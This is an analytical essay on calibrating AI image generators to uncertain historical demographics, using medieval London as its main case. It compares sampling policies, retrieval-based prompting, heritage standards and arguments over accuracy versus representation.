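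A measure based on ratios will catch the omission. The Kullback–Leibler divergence takes the logarithm of each reference share divided by the shown share and averages these values, weighted by the reference shares. It is 0.08 for Generator A and infinite for Generator B, because B gives zero probability to birthplaces that some Londoners had. An auditor could report the total variation distance along with each group's ratio, which would show that Generator A depicts people from southern Europe or beyond four times too often and that Generator B never depicts them.

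If the reference is a range, the fair comparison is with the closest set of shares inside it, so a generator anywhere in the range has a distance of zero. Even a perfectly calibrated generator will normally be some distance from a single reference because of chance. It would write about 20 biographies of people from southern Europe or beyond on average, but the number in any one sample would usually fall between 11 and 29.

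### One face, one crowd or a thousand outputs

Scoring generated people one at a time can reward a model for producing too little variety. Suppose a test picks a random Londoner from 1483 and gives the model a point if the biography it generates has the same birthplace. Always writing "England" would earn the point 94 per cent of the time, while drawing birthplaces in the correct proportions would earn it only 89 per cent of the time. Training a model to do well on this test would therefore train it to leave foreigners out.

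For a crowd, the useful question is how often it should include at least one member of a small group. If the group's share is p, each person has a chance of 1 − p of not belonging to it. If the people in the crowd are independent of each other, the chance that none of n people belongs to the group is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| People in the crowd | Chance of at least one member of a 1% group |
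|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 200 | 87% |

A group that makes up 1 per cent of a town should therefore be missing from most pictures of ten people but present in most pictures of a packed market. In a crowd of 20, it should appear in about 18 pictures in 100. No picture of 20 people can show a 1 per cent share, because one person is 5 per cent of the crowd. A rule to include at least one member of the group in every such picture would multiply its share by at least five.

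The formula overstates the chance of seeing a group whose members live or travel together. Suppose the 20 people on the street are five households of four, and everyone in a household belongs to the same group. The chance of seeing the 1 per cent group then falls from 18 per cent to 5 per cent, though when the group appears, at least four of its members are present. Foreigners in London clustered by ward, so a calibrated set of pictures would include many streets with no foreigners and a few with several.

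So matching the overall shares in a large set of outputs is not enough. The people in 100 crowds could match a 1 per cent share exactly even if all 20 members of the group appeared in one picture and none in the other 99. Jiang and colleagues therefore compare the combinations of people who appear together, as well as the overall proportions. They also warn that good average results can hide poor results in a particular batch.

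An auditor needs a large sample of generated people to show that a generator is leaving out a small group. A 2 per cent group would be missing from about one in twenty random samples of 150 people, so its absence from a generated sample that size is fairly good evidence of a fault. The sample needed is roughly three divided by the group's share of the population, or 300 people for a 1 per cent group and 1,500 for a 0.2 per cent group.

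### When scholars disagree about the share

Suppose one historian thinks a group made up 0.2 per cent of a town and another, equally credible, thinks it made up 8 per cent. These figures are invented. How often should a generated crowd of 20 include someone from the group?

The chance is 3.9 per cent if the lower figure is right and 81.1 per cent if the higher one is. Since the two figures are equally likely, the overall chance is the average of these two chances, 42.5 per cent. Averaging the two shares first, to get 4.1 per cent, and putting that into the formula gives 57 per cent, which is too high.

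The expected number of group members is 0.82 per crowd either way, but they are spread differently. If the group made up 8 per cent of the town, many crowds would have two or three members, and the extra ones would add nothing to the number of crowds with at least one. If it made up 0.2 per cent, hardly any crowd would have even one. Averaging the shares first spreads the same expected number more evenly, so more crowds have at least one member and fewer have two or more (20 per cent instead of 24 per cent).

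A developer who picks one historian's figure at random for each picture and draws the whole crowd from it gets the correct 42.5 per cent. Picking a new figure for every face gives 57 per cent, because each face then has a 4.1 per cent chance regardless of its neighbours. The total share across many pictures is the same either way, so an auditor who only counted faces would miss the mistake.

Statisticians call this kind of weighted average of forecasts a linear opinion pool, and the review *Forecast combinations* (2022) traces it back at least to 1961. It suits rival interpretations of the same evidence, where one side is right and the other wrong. It is less suitable for separate pieces of evidence that support each other. If tax lists and tooth enamel each pointed independently to a share between 2 and 10 per cent, the two together should narrow the range, but averaging them would leave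 it as wide as before. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) cites a proof that pooling two calibrated forecasts this way produces one that is too spread out. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) discusses alternatives that can correct for this.

### Objections

The result also depends heavily on how credible each historian is. If the higher figure had a one in ten chance of being right, 12 per cent of crowds should include someone from the group. If it had a nine in ten chance, 73 per cent should. Meteorologists can usually weight their sources by how well each has predicted the weather before, but historians' estimates of medieval populations have no comparable record. Weighting the two estimates equally is also a judgement, and it would reward anyone who published an extreme estimate.

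Testing the skull method on the Cambridgeshire skeletons would help show how much weight the London estimates deserve. Until then, a developer could publish results for several sets of weights, so that critics can see how much the results depend on the weights chosen.

Another objection is that calibration applies to sets of pictures, while a user may see only one. If a group that made up 1 per cent of the population appears in 18 of every hundred crowds, about one user in six will see someone from it. Some of those users may conclude that such people were on every street, while users who don't see anyone from the group may conclude that there were none.

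Research on graphs suggests that seeing several examples helps. In *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015) showed people either a conventional chart of uncertain measurements or an animation in which each frame was one possible outcome. People who saw the animation were much better at judging how often one quantity would exceed another. But they could watch up to 5,000 frames, and Hullman and colleagues note that seeing only a limited number gives an imprecise picture.

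*Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* (Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr, 2017) found a similar risk with hurricane forecasts. Maps with many possible storm tracks gave viewers a good idea of the overall uncertainty, but viewers judging one particular location could give too much weight to a single track. Neither study tested pictures of people, but a user with one generated street is in a worse position than someone with one storm track among many. Generating four pictures at once would help. If a group made up 1 per cent of the population and each picture showed 20 people, the group would appear in at least one of the four about 55 per cent of the time, and in all four only about once in a thousand requests.

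Always showing the typical crowd would avoid such surprises, but it would leave small groups out of every picture. Hu and colleagues discuss a similar argument, that users often want only the single best answer. They reply that a system still needs reliable probabilities to decide when one answer is enough and when to offer several. An image model could likewise give one typical street scene to a user who asks for an illustration and a varied set to a user who asks who lived there.

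Another objection is that the categories in the reference are modern. Nizam and Davis had a similar problem even with present-day populations. Their system uses racial and ethnic labels in its prompts because official statistics use them. But they measure the results by skin tone, because race can't be read reliably from a face. They therefore don't claim that matching a racial target produces any particular mix of skin tones.

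For the Middle Ages, the reference should use categories that the evidence supports, such as birthplace or ancestry, with a separate estimate of how often these were visible. Suppose that 1 per cent of a town had a West African grandparent and that half of these people looked noticeably different from their neighbours. About 10 per cent of crowds of 20 should then include someone recognisably of that ancestry, although 18 per cent would include someone who had it. The "half" is a guess, but stating it is better than assuming that ancestry always shows.

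### Three policies for disputed cases

A developer depicting a population whose makeup is disputed could sample across the views, follow the best-supported one, or show alternatives. The table compares these policies for the two invented estimates and crowds of 20.

| Policy | Pictures per hundred that include the group |
|---|---|
| Sample across the views, equally weighted | About 43 |
| Follow the 0.2% estimate | About 4 |
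| Follow the 8% estimate | About 81 |
| Show alternatives | About 4 in one labelled set and 81 in the other |

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes similar options for questions on which people's values differ. A model can give each answer as often as a chosen population would, present all the reasonable answers together, or adopt a particular perspective when asked. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that developers should state whose judgements define success. For medieval demography, these should be specialists' judgements, because popularity doesn't make a belief about 1350 more likely to be true. Even a count of specialists could mislead if most of them rely on the same study.

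**Sampling across the views** works best when people will use many pictures together without captions, such as background scenes in a series of films set in different towns. It limits the damage if one estimate is badly wrong. It is less suitable for a game set in one town, where the population shouldn't change from street to street.

Whether sampling is better than following one view depends on how much worse a large error is than a small one. Suppose the lower estimate has a 60 per cent chance of being right. Following it would put the group's share off by 3.1 percentage points on average, while sampling would put it off by 3.7. If the aim is to minimise the average error, following the more credible view is better, even when its lead is small. But following it has a 40 per cent chance of being off by 7.8 points, whereas the overall share from sampling would never be off by more than 4.7.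 A developer who is mainly worried about large errors should sample.

Sampling also requires a reliable source of randomness, and a language model is not one. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked six models to write 1,000 prompts each for pictures of a person in a coat, and gave them exact racial shares to follow. GPT-4o made 33.5 per cent of the people Asian when the target was 6.5 per cent, and none Hispanic when the target was 20 per cent. Its total variation distance from the target was 39 points, compared with 7 for Qwen3-32B, the best of the six.

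Asking for several people at once can cause a different error. In *Failure to Mix* (2025), five language models asked for ten random answers in one response varied too little, usually giving the answer "1" exactly once. A model that does the same with people might put exactly one foreigner in almost every crowd of ten. If a tenth of a town's people were foreign, only 39 per cent of such crowds should have exactly one foreigner, and 35 per cent should have none.

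The solution is to have ordinary software make the random choice and pass the result to the model. Image generators don't always draw what a prompt asks for, so Jiang and colleagues add a step. Their method chooses the group at random, then keeps generating until an output matches it. This can take many attempts. If Generator B were slightly less rigid and made 0.4 per cent of its Londoners northern European immigrants and 0.1 per cent southern European or from farther away, matching the reference would take about 31 attempts per biography on average. If it never produced a group at all, the method would fail for that group. *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints* (2025) instead adjusts the model, looking for the smallest change that makes its average outputs meet set targets.

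**Following the best-supported view** works best when the evidence strongly favors one view. The DNA evidence about Beachy Head Woman is now so strong that a model would be wrong to show her with African ancestry in one picture out of ten just because experts once read her skull that way. This policy also suits a single picture with no room for explanation. But it hides how close the decision was, and the best-supported view of her origin changed twice in about a decade.

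Showing alternatives works best when the dispute matters to the user, the views are about equally credible, and there is room to label them. Shaw, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention*, tested a similar approach with 29 people, who used four interfaces to make collages about subjects such as the Second World War. One interface offered competing interpretations of a prompt, each with a source and a reason taken from Wikipedia. Another rewrote prompts to add diversity without explanation.

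When the interface offered sourced interpretations, 67 per cent of the images people added showed what they had already intended, compared with 95 per cent when the interface added diversity silently. This suggests that the sourced interpretations were better at giving people ideas they hadn't considered. People often rejected the unexplained diversity as inaccurate, and one complained that the people shown in China's Communist revolution seemed to have been dropped in from the present day. But the study measured whether people reconsidered their assumptions, not whether their assumptions became more accurate. The sourced interface was also designed to favour controversial interpretations, so a history tool that copied it would overstate fringe views.

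Sorensen and colleagues warn about this kind of false balance and suggest stating how much support each answer has. For the invented town, viewers would have to get that information mostly from labels. A typical picture based on the lower estimate would include nobody from the group, and one based on the higher estimate would include one or two people. Most viewers wouldn't notice the difference without being told, and anyone who copied a picture without its label would pass on one historian's estimate as if nobody disputed it.

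## How can generators be made to follow the evidence and show doubt?

Even if a developer works out a fair demographic range for London in 1350, an image generator can still draw an inaccurate street scene if it doesn't receive that range in a form it can use. Researchers have tried several ways to supply such information, mostly for requests with one right answer. When the answer is disputed, viewers also need some explanation of the uncertainty.

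### Fact-Augmented Intervention

Wan and colleagues, whose DoFaiR benchmark measured how diversity instructions reduce accuracy, also proposed a remedy, Fact-Augmented Intervention. Before DALL·E 3 generates an image, GPT-4o adds information to the prompt about the race or gender of the people who took part in the event depicted. Depending on the version, GPT-4o either relies on its own knowledge or turns passages retrieved from Wikipedia into instructions about who should appear. The diversity instruction stays in the prompt, but the facts limit its effect.

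The table gives the results for race, using the diversity instruction that people of any race can hold the role. The first column of figures shows the average share of the seven racial groups that a picture correctly showed as present or absent.

| Prompt given to DALL·E 3 | Groups correct | Extra groups per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| Diversity instruction | 56.4% | 2.2 |
| With "Think step by step" | 62.9% | 1.6 |
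| With recalled facts | 60.9% | 1.8 |
| With retrieved facts | 69.5% | 1.0 |

Retrieval more than made up for the harm done by the diversity instruction. Wan and colleagues report a gain of over 22 per cent relative to the lower score, which is a rise of about 13 percentage points. The average picture went from about four correct groups out of seven to nearly five.

Recalled facts helped much less. With this instruction they did worse than telling the language model to think step by step, and with the other instruction they did only about one point better. Wan and colleagues warn against relying on step-by-step reasoning alone, because the model could work out that only men took part in an event and then plan how to add women, still following the diversity instruction. Wan and colleagues could not test the method on Stable Diffusion, which failed to produce meaningful pictures from such long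 prompts.

The gain from retrieval may also be partly circular, because the benchmark's answer key came from GPT-4o's reading of Wikipedia too. If a Wikipedia article were wrong about who served on a ship, the mistake could enter both the picture and the answer key, and the benchmark would count the picture as correct.

DoFaiR also has only one answer for each role, so it can't be used to test how the method handles conflicting or outdated sources. For London's plague victims, a search might return news coverage of the skull study, Abulafia's article or both. GPT-4o would then have to turn them into an instruction about who appears, but the method has no rule for weighing a disputed classification against a general objection. A search for Beachy Head Woman could also return mostly outdated pages, so retrieval only helps if the system checks the dates and identifies that the later study replaced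 the earlier ones.

### Agents that search the web

Newer systems search the open web and determine when to stop searching. *Gen-Searcher* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to search for text and pictures, open web pages, and write a detailed prompt with reference images attached. On a benchmark of 630 prompts that require outside knowledge, the method raised the score of the image generator Qwen-Image by about 16 points. Nano Banana Pro, which could already search for text, gained about three points.

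Those scores would be a weak guide to historical scenes, because an AI judge compared each picture with a reference image generated by Nano Banana Pro. A generated picture of a medieval market could therefore score well by resembling the reference image, even if both were historically inaccurate.

Even finding the right reference picture is difficult. *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 500 prompts about things in the news in July 2026, such as new products and sports kits, for which at least half of the image search results showed the wrong thing. Search agents built on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 found a correct reference for only about half the prompts. A much smaller model, Ranger-8B, found one for 67 per cent after training on about 15,000 successful searches. It first used text to work out what the object should look like, then checked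 candidate pictures against that text and each other, and cropped out anything irrelevant.

This routine would suit a securely identified medieval object, such as a particular brooch in a museum. It is riskier for people, because pictures may agree only because they share a source. Ten websites that show the 2013 face of Beachy Head Woman are all copying the same reconstruction. Li and colleagues also discarded any prompt whose search results supported two or more different answers, so their test excludes the disputed cases that matter most here.

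*World-To-Image* (2025) tells the agent that picks reference images, "You must select at least one image." If every available picture of a fourteenth-century street were a Victorian painting or a film still, the agent would still have to choose one. The instructions in *ToolArtist* (2026) are better suited to history. Its agent searches, writes a visual description, draws, reviews the result and returns either a picture or the reason for failure. A history tool could also give "the sources disagree" as a reason.

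### Planning who appears

In systems like these, a language model plans the scene before the image generator starts, and it can set who is present, what they are doing and what they look like. This is a good stage for a diversity instruction, because the model can vary whatever the evidence leaves open. For a picture of the US Founding Fathers, it could vary age and posture but not sex. For a London street, it could vary age, build and wealth widely, and birthplace within the range from the tax lists.

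Two studies of bias support adapting instructions to each prompt. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, adaptive instructions reduced bias more than deleting the developer's standing instructions did, and gave steadier results. In *KG-FairDiff* (2026), a language model rewrites the prompt using about 1,200 stored facts about cultures and biases. A separate check accepts the new wording only if it lowers a measure of unfairness and stays close enough to what the user wrote.

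A history tool could keep that check but replace the measure of unfairness with the distance from an evidence-based range. With the original measure, it could reject an accurate crowd for being too uniform.

The planner also has to convert each group's share into a number of people to depict. Nizam and Davis multiply the share by the number of pictures and round to the nearest whole number. That works well for a hundred portraits, but in a batch of four, any group below 12.5 per cent gets no pictures. If 6 per cent of Londoners were foreign-born, a user who requested four portraits at a time would never see a foreign-born Londoner, however many batches they made. Random draws by ordinary software avoid this.

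### Better training material, or a question to the user

A good plan can still fail if the image generator has learned a strong default. When De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić prompted Stable Diffusion XL to make photorealistic pictures, its pictures of the 1910s changed from mostly black and white to mostly paintings, and its pictures of the 1950s changed to mostly illustrations.

Training on curated material might weaken such defaults. A museum could supply reconstructions checked by specialists, with captions giving the place, date and strength of the evidence. But retraining costs a lot, most users can't do it, and Nizam and Davis note that it may reduce picture quality or make a model forget things it should keep. The material can also become outdated. A model trained in 2020 on the best available museum displays could have learned the wrong face for Beachy Head Woman.

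Ranger-8B and Gen-Searcher suggest that developers could save resources by training the search model instead of the image generator. Developers could then correct a mistake by updating the sources.

Asking the user is even easier. If a prompt only says "medieval", the tool could ask, "Where and when is this set?" Users who don't know could accept a place and date that the tool explicitly suggests. This wouldn't settle a dispute about who lived in London in 1350, because the place and year are already specified.

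Nobody seems to have tested that question for historical scenes. The nearest evidence is the collage study by Shaw and colleagues, in which two of the four interfaces offered suggestions for people to choose or edit before the final pictures appeared. Participants rated both as more appropriate than the interfaces that drew immediately, and as giving them more control. That is encouraging, but participants had an hour-long session and a task that rewarded thought. Someone making a quick slide might find the extra question annoying.

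### What the heritage standards require

Archaeologists faced a similar problem when computer graphics let them rebuild ruined temples on screen. Cazzaro observes in *Digital 3D Reconstructions* that people often mistake photorealism for authenticity, which should mean fidelity to physical, written or pictorial sources. Image generators make this mistake more likely because they can produce a photorealistic face as easily as a sketch.

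The best-known standard is the London Charter of 2006 (version 2.1, February 2009). Under its *Principle 4*, the makers of a reconstruction should tell users whether it shows something as it exists, a restoration based on evidence or a hypothesis, and how uncertain it is. They should publish a complete list of sources and a record of their decisions (paradata), and make clear where one guess depends on another. In an image of a London crowd, for example, the number of African faces depends on how often the skull method misclassifies Europeans, so the record should link the two.

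The London Charter's *The Principles* also sets out a more basic rule, that makers should normally use a computer visualisation only when it is the most appropriate method. If a student asks how many Africans lived in medieval London, a paragraph is a better answer than a picture. A tool that can write and draw could offer the paragraph first.

The Seville Principles adapt the Charter to archaeology. The International Council on Monuments and Sites (ICOMOS) endorsed them in December 2017 (ICOMOS, *Resolutions of the General Assembly*, 2017). In an earlier draft, which Lopez-Menchero and Grande present in *The Principles of the Seville Charter*, the rule for disputed cases is that makers should show alternative versions if these are equally valid scientifically, and otherwise only the main hypothesis.

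The rule works well for Beachy Head Woman, but it is harder to apply to London, where specialists disagree on how the estimates compare. It also leaves out a second hypothesis that is slightly weaker but still quite likely. Combining the rule with the London Charter's statement of uncertainty would help, since a caption could mention the hypothesis that the picture doesn't show.

The draft also has a rule against idealised crowds. Reconstructions should include buildings in varying condition and people of different sizes and weights, and should avoid people "who look like models". Image generators tend to break this rule by default.

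Neither standard has much force on its own. *Project to Operationalize the Seville Principles* (Frischer and Bendicho, 2025) proposes an oversight committee, voluntary registration and a Seal of Compliance for projects that pass peer review. The seal would distinguish reconstructions based on sources from artistic ones. Reviewers couldn't check every picture from a commercial generator, but they could check how it chooses sources and records its decisions.

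Makers can also show doubt within the picture. For example, a plain grey version of Beachy Head Woman's face would have stayed valid through every change in her supposed ancestry. Grey works well for one face in a museum, but a whole street of grey people would look like statues. A tool could still offer the grey street beside the coloured version.

A short note on the evidence, such as "based on 17 disputed skulls", is much more informative to a viewer than a bare score such as "confidence: 0.3". The system built by Nizam and Davis, for example, might record group shares for "doctor" with a confidence of 0.82. A low score could mean that nobody has studied the question or that good studies conflict, and a viewer needs to know which. The system treats both cases the same way, by falling back on a preset mixture.

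### Generated scenes in television documentaries

Recent German history programmes show how this works without such notes. Warkus, who criticised the generated tavern scene of Boston in 1773, argues that documentary makers increasingly use AI footage as long as it looks somehow historical. One programme apparently included footage that nobody ever filmed of Silke Maier-Witt, a former member of the West German terrorist group Red Army Faction. Warkus attributes the carelessness to people, since AI reproduces what is already present in media history.

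A reader commented beneath the article that little has changed, since documentaries used to fill such gaps with amateur actors who often wore the wrong hats too. This is a fair point about the tavern scene, because viewers generally know that nobody filmed the Boston conspirators and can treat it as a re-enactment whether it shows actors or generated figures.

The objection is much weaker for Maier-Witt. Real footage of the 1970s exists, so viewers could easily mistake a generated clip for archive footage. An actor playing her would at least have a different face. Under the London Charter, the programme would have to label the clip as a hypothetical scene. Ideally the label would appear on screen while the clip plays, because a notice in the closing credits would come too late for most viewers.

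Medieval scenes fall between these cases. Viewers won't mistake a generated plague-year street for archive film, but they may assume that a historian decided who should be in the crowd.

### When do people accept diverse images?

Shaw and colleagues found that people were more willing to accept diverse pictures when they could see a reason for them. Of the 29 participants, 81 per cent ranked the interface that offered sourced interpretations higher for appropriateness than the one that silently added diversity, and 86 per cent ranked it higher for control. Participants gave diversity as a reason for adding 45 per cent of their images with the sourced interface and 24 per cent with the silent one, though the paper's introduction gives these figures as 48 and 28 per cent. The silent interface did slightly worse on this measure than a plain one that did not try to add diversity.

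Two examples show what participants counted as a good reason. One participant hesitated to include women of colour in a collage about women's suffrage because many American suffrage leaders had held racist views, but changed their mind after reading that Black women had led their own organisations. Another asked for the signing of the Declaration of Independence, saw an interpretation based on Haiti's declaration, and accepted that the prompt had been ambiguous. The same participant had resisted pictures that put a racially mixed group at the American signing.

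In both cases the interface found different events or people that really were diverse, rather than changing who attended a known event. A history tool could do the same for London by suggesting a scene among foreign merchants at the docks, which would show more variety than one in Cheapside without exaggerating the city's diversity.

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić cite this study as evidence that neither strict accuracy nor unrestricted diversity is enough by itself. The evidence is rather thin for audiences in general, because all 29 participants were students at one American university and were making collages, not watching a film or reading a textbook. Explanations also have limits. One participant wanted to represent Sudanese Arabs in a collage of Arab people, but rejected a picture of a Sudanese Arab because it felt unfamiliar. Viewers could reject well-sourced pictures of medieval people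 for the same reason.

People's opinions of a picture don't show what they learn from it. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) reports four experiments in which participants looked at six generated images and answered questions. Participants who saw images from a more inclusive version of Stable Diffusion XL gave less biased answers than people who saw no images. Whether the label credited AI or an artist made no significant difference.

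A label that only names the maker may therefore do little to limit a picture's influence. The experiments did not test captions explaining how much of a picture is based on evidence. Lopez-Menchero and Grande's draft recommends visitor studies for reconstructions made for the public, and those studies could test such captions.

### One request, from sources to caption

Suppose a teacher asks for "a London street in 1350" for a lesson on who lived there. The tool prompts the teacher for a street and the number of pictures, and the teacher chooses Cheapside and one picture, with room for a caption. The tool then gathers the evidence and determines how to use it. The figures in the last column are choices made for this example.

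| Detail | Evidence | What the tool uses |
|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | About 6% of Londoners were foreign-born in 1483, but there is no list for 1350 | 6%, mostly from the Low Countries and Germany |
| African ancestry | 17 of 145 skulls, disputed; corrected estimates run from almost none to 13% | 0.2%, 2% or 13%, with weights of 50%, 40% and 10% |
| Age and build | No exact shares | A wide mixture, including older people |
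| Crowding | The plague may have killed 60% of Londoners | A thin crowd of 20 adults and some closed shops |

Ordinary software makes the random choices. It uses the weights to pick one of the three estimates for African ancestry, then applies that estimate to the whole crowd. With these weights, about one picture in four would include at least one person of mostly African ancestry. The weights are a judgement, so the tool has to record them where a critic can find them.

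In this case the software picks the 2 per cent estimate and draws nobody of African ancestry and one foreigner, a weaver from Flanders. The planner describes each of the 20 people in the prompt, including the weaver, who looks much like the neighbours. The developer has to make sure that no later rewriting step changes these descriptions. After the picture appears, a vision model checks for modern objects and counts the people, and the tool redraws the scene if they don't match the plan. A face classifier can't confirm that the Fleming is there, so the caption has to mention him:

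> This is an AI reconstruction of Cheapside in 1350, with invented faces. One of the 20 people, the weaver, was born in Flanders. About 6 per cent of Londoners were born abroad in 1483, but nobody knows the figure for 1350. Some Londoners may have had African ancestry. Estimates based on skulls range from almost none to about one in eight, and specialists disagree about the method. Nobody in this picture has African ancestry, but about one in four pictures made this way would include someone who does.

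The caption is long for a worksheet, but the teacher asked who lived there, and the picture alone would have made the answer look more certain than it is. For a book cover, the first two sentences might be enough, with a link to the rest.

With each captioned picture, the tool stores the sources and their dates, the three estimates and their weights, the random draw, the full prompt and the version of the image generator. If geneticists test the 17 disputed skeletons, the developer can then find every picture that relied on the old estimates, correct the captions and offer the teacher a new version.

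## Should a generator match the evidence, widen representation or do as the user asks?

The teacher's picture of Cheapside shows 20 people, none of African ancestry, as a result of the random draw. People could object to it for opposite reasons. A historian who distrusts the skull study might say the 13 per cent estimate deserved no weight. A scholar of medieval race might regret giving a class another all-white London. A different teacher might want a mixed crowd for a school play, and a cautious developer might prefer not to draw a disputed population.

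Supporters of these three approaches would probably agree on how to depict the US Founding Fathers, whose race is settled, unless a user explicitly asked to recast them. They disagree about what to do when the evidence allows several answers.

### Match the evidence

A picture of medieval London is harder for a pupil to question than a written claim, because it doesn't include any reasons. The experiments with generated faces suggest that pictures can still change minds. A false picture can also hide an injustice, as when Gemini's images of racially mixed German soldiers made a racist state's army look as if it had recruited without regard to race.

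Abulafia gives the historian's version of this argument. He says scholars should study the evidence before they settle on an argument, and accuses some of doing the reverse. For example, he says some writers decided that the rebel Perkin Warbeck was a son of Edward IV and then read every document to fit. He also warns against treating the English surname Black as a sign of African descent, because it more probably came from a blacksmith or from someone's black hair.

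The best reply is that this rule also applies to the all-white street. If few archaeologists recorded ancestry, as Redfern and colleagues complain, then uniform whiteness was also partly assumed before the evidence was gathered. Even Abulafia's account includes an occasional African sailor, so it doesn't support a generator that never draws one. He adds that medieval Italians described African slaves as olive-skinned or even white, so the sailor might not match a modern viewer's idea of an African.

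Matching the evidence therefore means showing rare groups rarely, rather than always drawing the most familiar crowd. It doesn't settle how rare those groups were.

### Widen representation

The case for widening representation is fairly simple for present-day scenes. Baum and Villasenor found that adding "diverse and representative" to prompts produced more varied people, and concluded that images often lack diversity by default. But they want a street scene to match the population of its city, so their argument supports widening only up to the real mixture. Going beyond that mixture in medieval scenes needs another argument, and some medievalists have supplied part of one.

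In August 2017 white nationalists marched in Charlottesville, Virginia, some of them carrying shields with medieval emblems. Later that month Dorothy Kim, a scholar of medieval literature, published the essay *Teaching Medieval Studies in a Time of White Supremacy*. Kim argued that white nationalists rely on an imagined all-white Middle Ages, and that medievalists who stay silent about this leave students to guess where they stand.

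Geraldine Heng's *The Invention of Race in the European Middle Ages* (2018) argues that race is relevant to the period. Heng uses "race" for the practice of treating selected differences between people, religious as well as physical, as fixed and fundamental, then distributing power accordingly. Her main English example is the Jews, whom the Crown ordered to wear a badge in 1218 and expelled in 1290. She also discusses the thirteenth-century statue of St Maurice in Magdeburg Cathedral, which shows him as a Black African knight.

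This argument implies that a generator's default output isn't neutral, even if the developer leaves it alone. Models learn what the Middle Ages looked like largely from later paintings and films, whose makers mostly assumed that everyone was white. If that image now helps a political movement, a developer has a reason to correct it without waiting for more genetic evidence.

Other medievalists disagree with parts of this. William Chester Jordan's *Why "Race"?* (2001) had already argued against using the word "race" for medieval groups, because it carries modern ideas. Rachel Fulton Brown, a historian at the University of Chicago, rejected Kim's demand that medievalists declare their opposition to white supremacy and argued that teaching the history was the better answer.

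Their disputes are mainly about concepts and teaching, whereas a generator needs population shares. The statue of St Maurice shows that a German sculptor could portray a Black knight convincingly, perhaps after seeing an African person, but it isn't evidence that any Africans lived in London. The political misuse of a false picture also doesn't justify replacing it with another false one. The replacement could even help the people it is meant to oppose, as Gemini's pictures may have done in 2024.

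Heng's English example also shows how careless widening can mislead. England expelled its Jews in 1290. In 1350 it still had no open Jewish community, and only a very few converts remained in a royal house in London. A generator that added a Jewish shopkeeper to a scene of Cheapside that year for variety would hide the expulsion.

Choosing more varied subjects is a better way to widen representation than adding invented residents to a scene. A textbook with pictures of a Norfolk village and the market in Palermo would show a much more mixed Middle Ages than one with pictures of two English villages.

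### Do as the user asks

Medieval people recast the past too. In the *Second Shepherds' Play*, from Yorkshire, the shepherds of the Nativity complain about English weather and greedy gentry, and swear by the cross before Christ is born. More recently, the musical *Hamilton* (2015) cast mostly non-white actors as the Founding Fathers, and the film *The Green Knight* (2021) cast Dev Patel as King Arthur's nephew Gawain. A tool that refused to illustrate such ideas would be more restrictive than theatre or film.

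Developers have at least partly endorsed doing as the user asks. Raghavan wrote that a user who asks for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get what they asked for. OpenAI takes the same view of explicit requests to recast historical figures.

Recasting also has critics. The historian Lyra Monteiro argued in 2016 that *Hamilton* casts Black actors as white founders while leaving out the Black people who lived around them. A theatre audience knows that George Washington was white, but a generated still of the same scene may reach someone who doesn't and who sees it without the programme or the songs.

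A game that advertises its realism can't easily answer criticism by saying it is fiction. *Kingdom Come: Deliverance* (2018) is set in rural Bohemia in 1403, and its Czech makers promoted it as realistic. When critics objected to its all-white cast, its director, Daniel Vávra, defended it as historically accurate. The 2025 sequel added the rich mining town of Kuttenberg and a scholar from Mali called Musa, and some players then complained about him. One well-travelled man in a wealthy town is much easier to defend than a Malian in every village, though nobody has evidence that such a man was there.

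The main weakness of following the user is that most users don't say who should be in the picture. The prompt "a London street in 1350" specifies the place and date but not the people, so the generator needs some other basis for deciding whom to show.

### Decline or warn

Where evidence is thin, a developer could have the model decline to draw people, or could attach a warning to the images. Declining avoids misleading anyone with a picture, and the London Charter's rule about choosing the most appropriate method supports a mild version of this approach.

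In 2024, Raghavan combined the pause on Gemini's pictures of people with a warning that it might be unreliable on current events and "hot-button topics", and he recommended Google Search for those. He would not promise that Gemini would never again produce embarrassing or inaccurate results.

Refusing a request can look like a judgement about the people concerned, as Gemini's earlier refusals of harmless requests show. The White House's July 2025 order on federal purchases of AI, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, criticises a model that would not celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of others. A tool that refused only medieval scenes with disputed ancestry would soon attract similar complaints.

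Thin evidence is normal for the distant past. Hardly any medieval village has left evidence of its residents' ancestry, so a rule against depicting people without such evidence would exclude most medieval scenes with faces. Users would then turn to a Victorian painting, a film still or a less careful generator. Warnings restrict users less, but people will stop reading them if every picture has the same one. They are most useful when they name the doubtful detail and that detail matters to the user.

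### Who is harmed by each mistake

People who favour widening representation often stress the harm of leaving people out, which can teach Black British children that nobody like them belonged to England's past. People who favour matching the evidence often stress the harm of adding people who weren't there. This can teach the whole class that a society was more open than it was, which wrongs the people it excluded. It can also make viewers doubt sound evidence, such as the West African ancestry of the girl buried at Updown.

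A simple model shows how much this disagreement matters. Suppose that harm is proportional to the size of the error, and that each percentage point of under-showing a group does r times as much harm as a point of over-showing it. The least harmful choice is then the lowest share for which the chance that the true share is no higher reaches:

r ÷ (r + 1)

The table applies this to the three estimates in the Cheapside example: 0.2 per cent (weighted 50 per cent), 2 per cent (40 per cent) and 13 per cent (10 per cent).

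| Harm of under-showing, relative to over-showing (r) | r ÷ (r + 1) | Share to show |
|---|---|---|
| Half as bad (0.5) | 33% | 0.2% |
| Twice as bad (2) | 67% | 2% |
| Eight times as bad (8) | 89% | 2% |
| Twenty times as bad (20) | 95% | 13% |

Raising the share shown from 2 per cent to 3 per cent would have a 10 per cent chance of correcting an omission and a 90 per cent chance of adding to an exaggeration. The change is worthwhile only if omission is more than nine times as bad as exaggeration.

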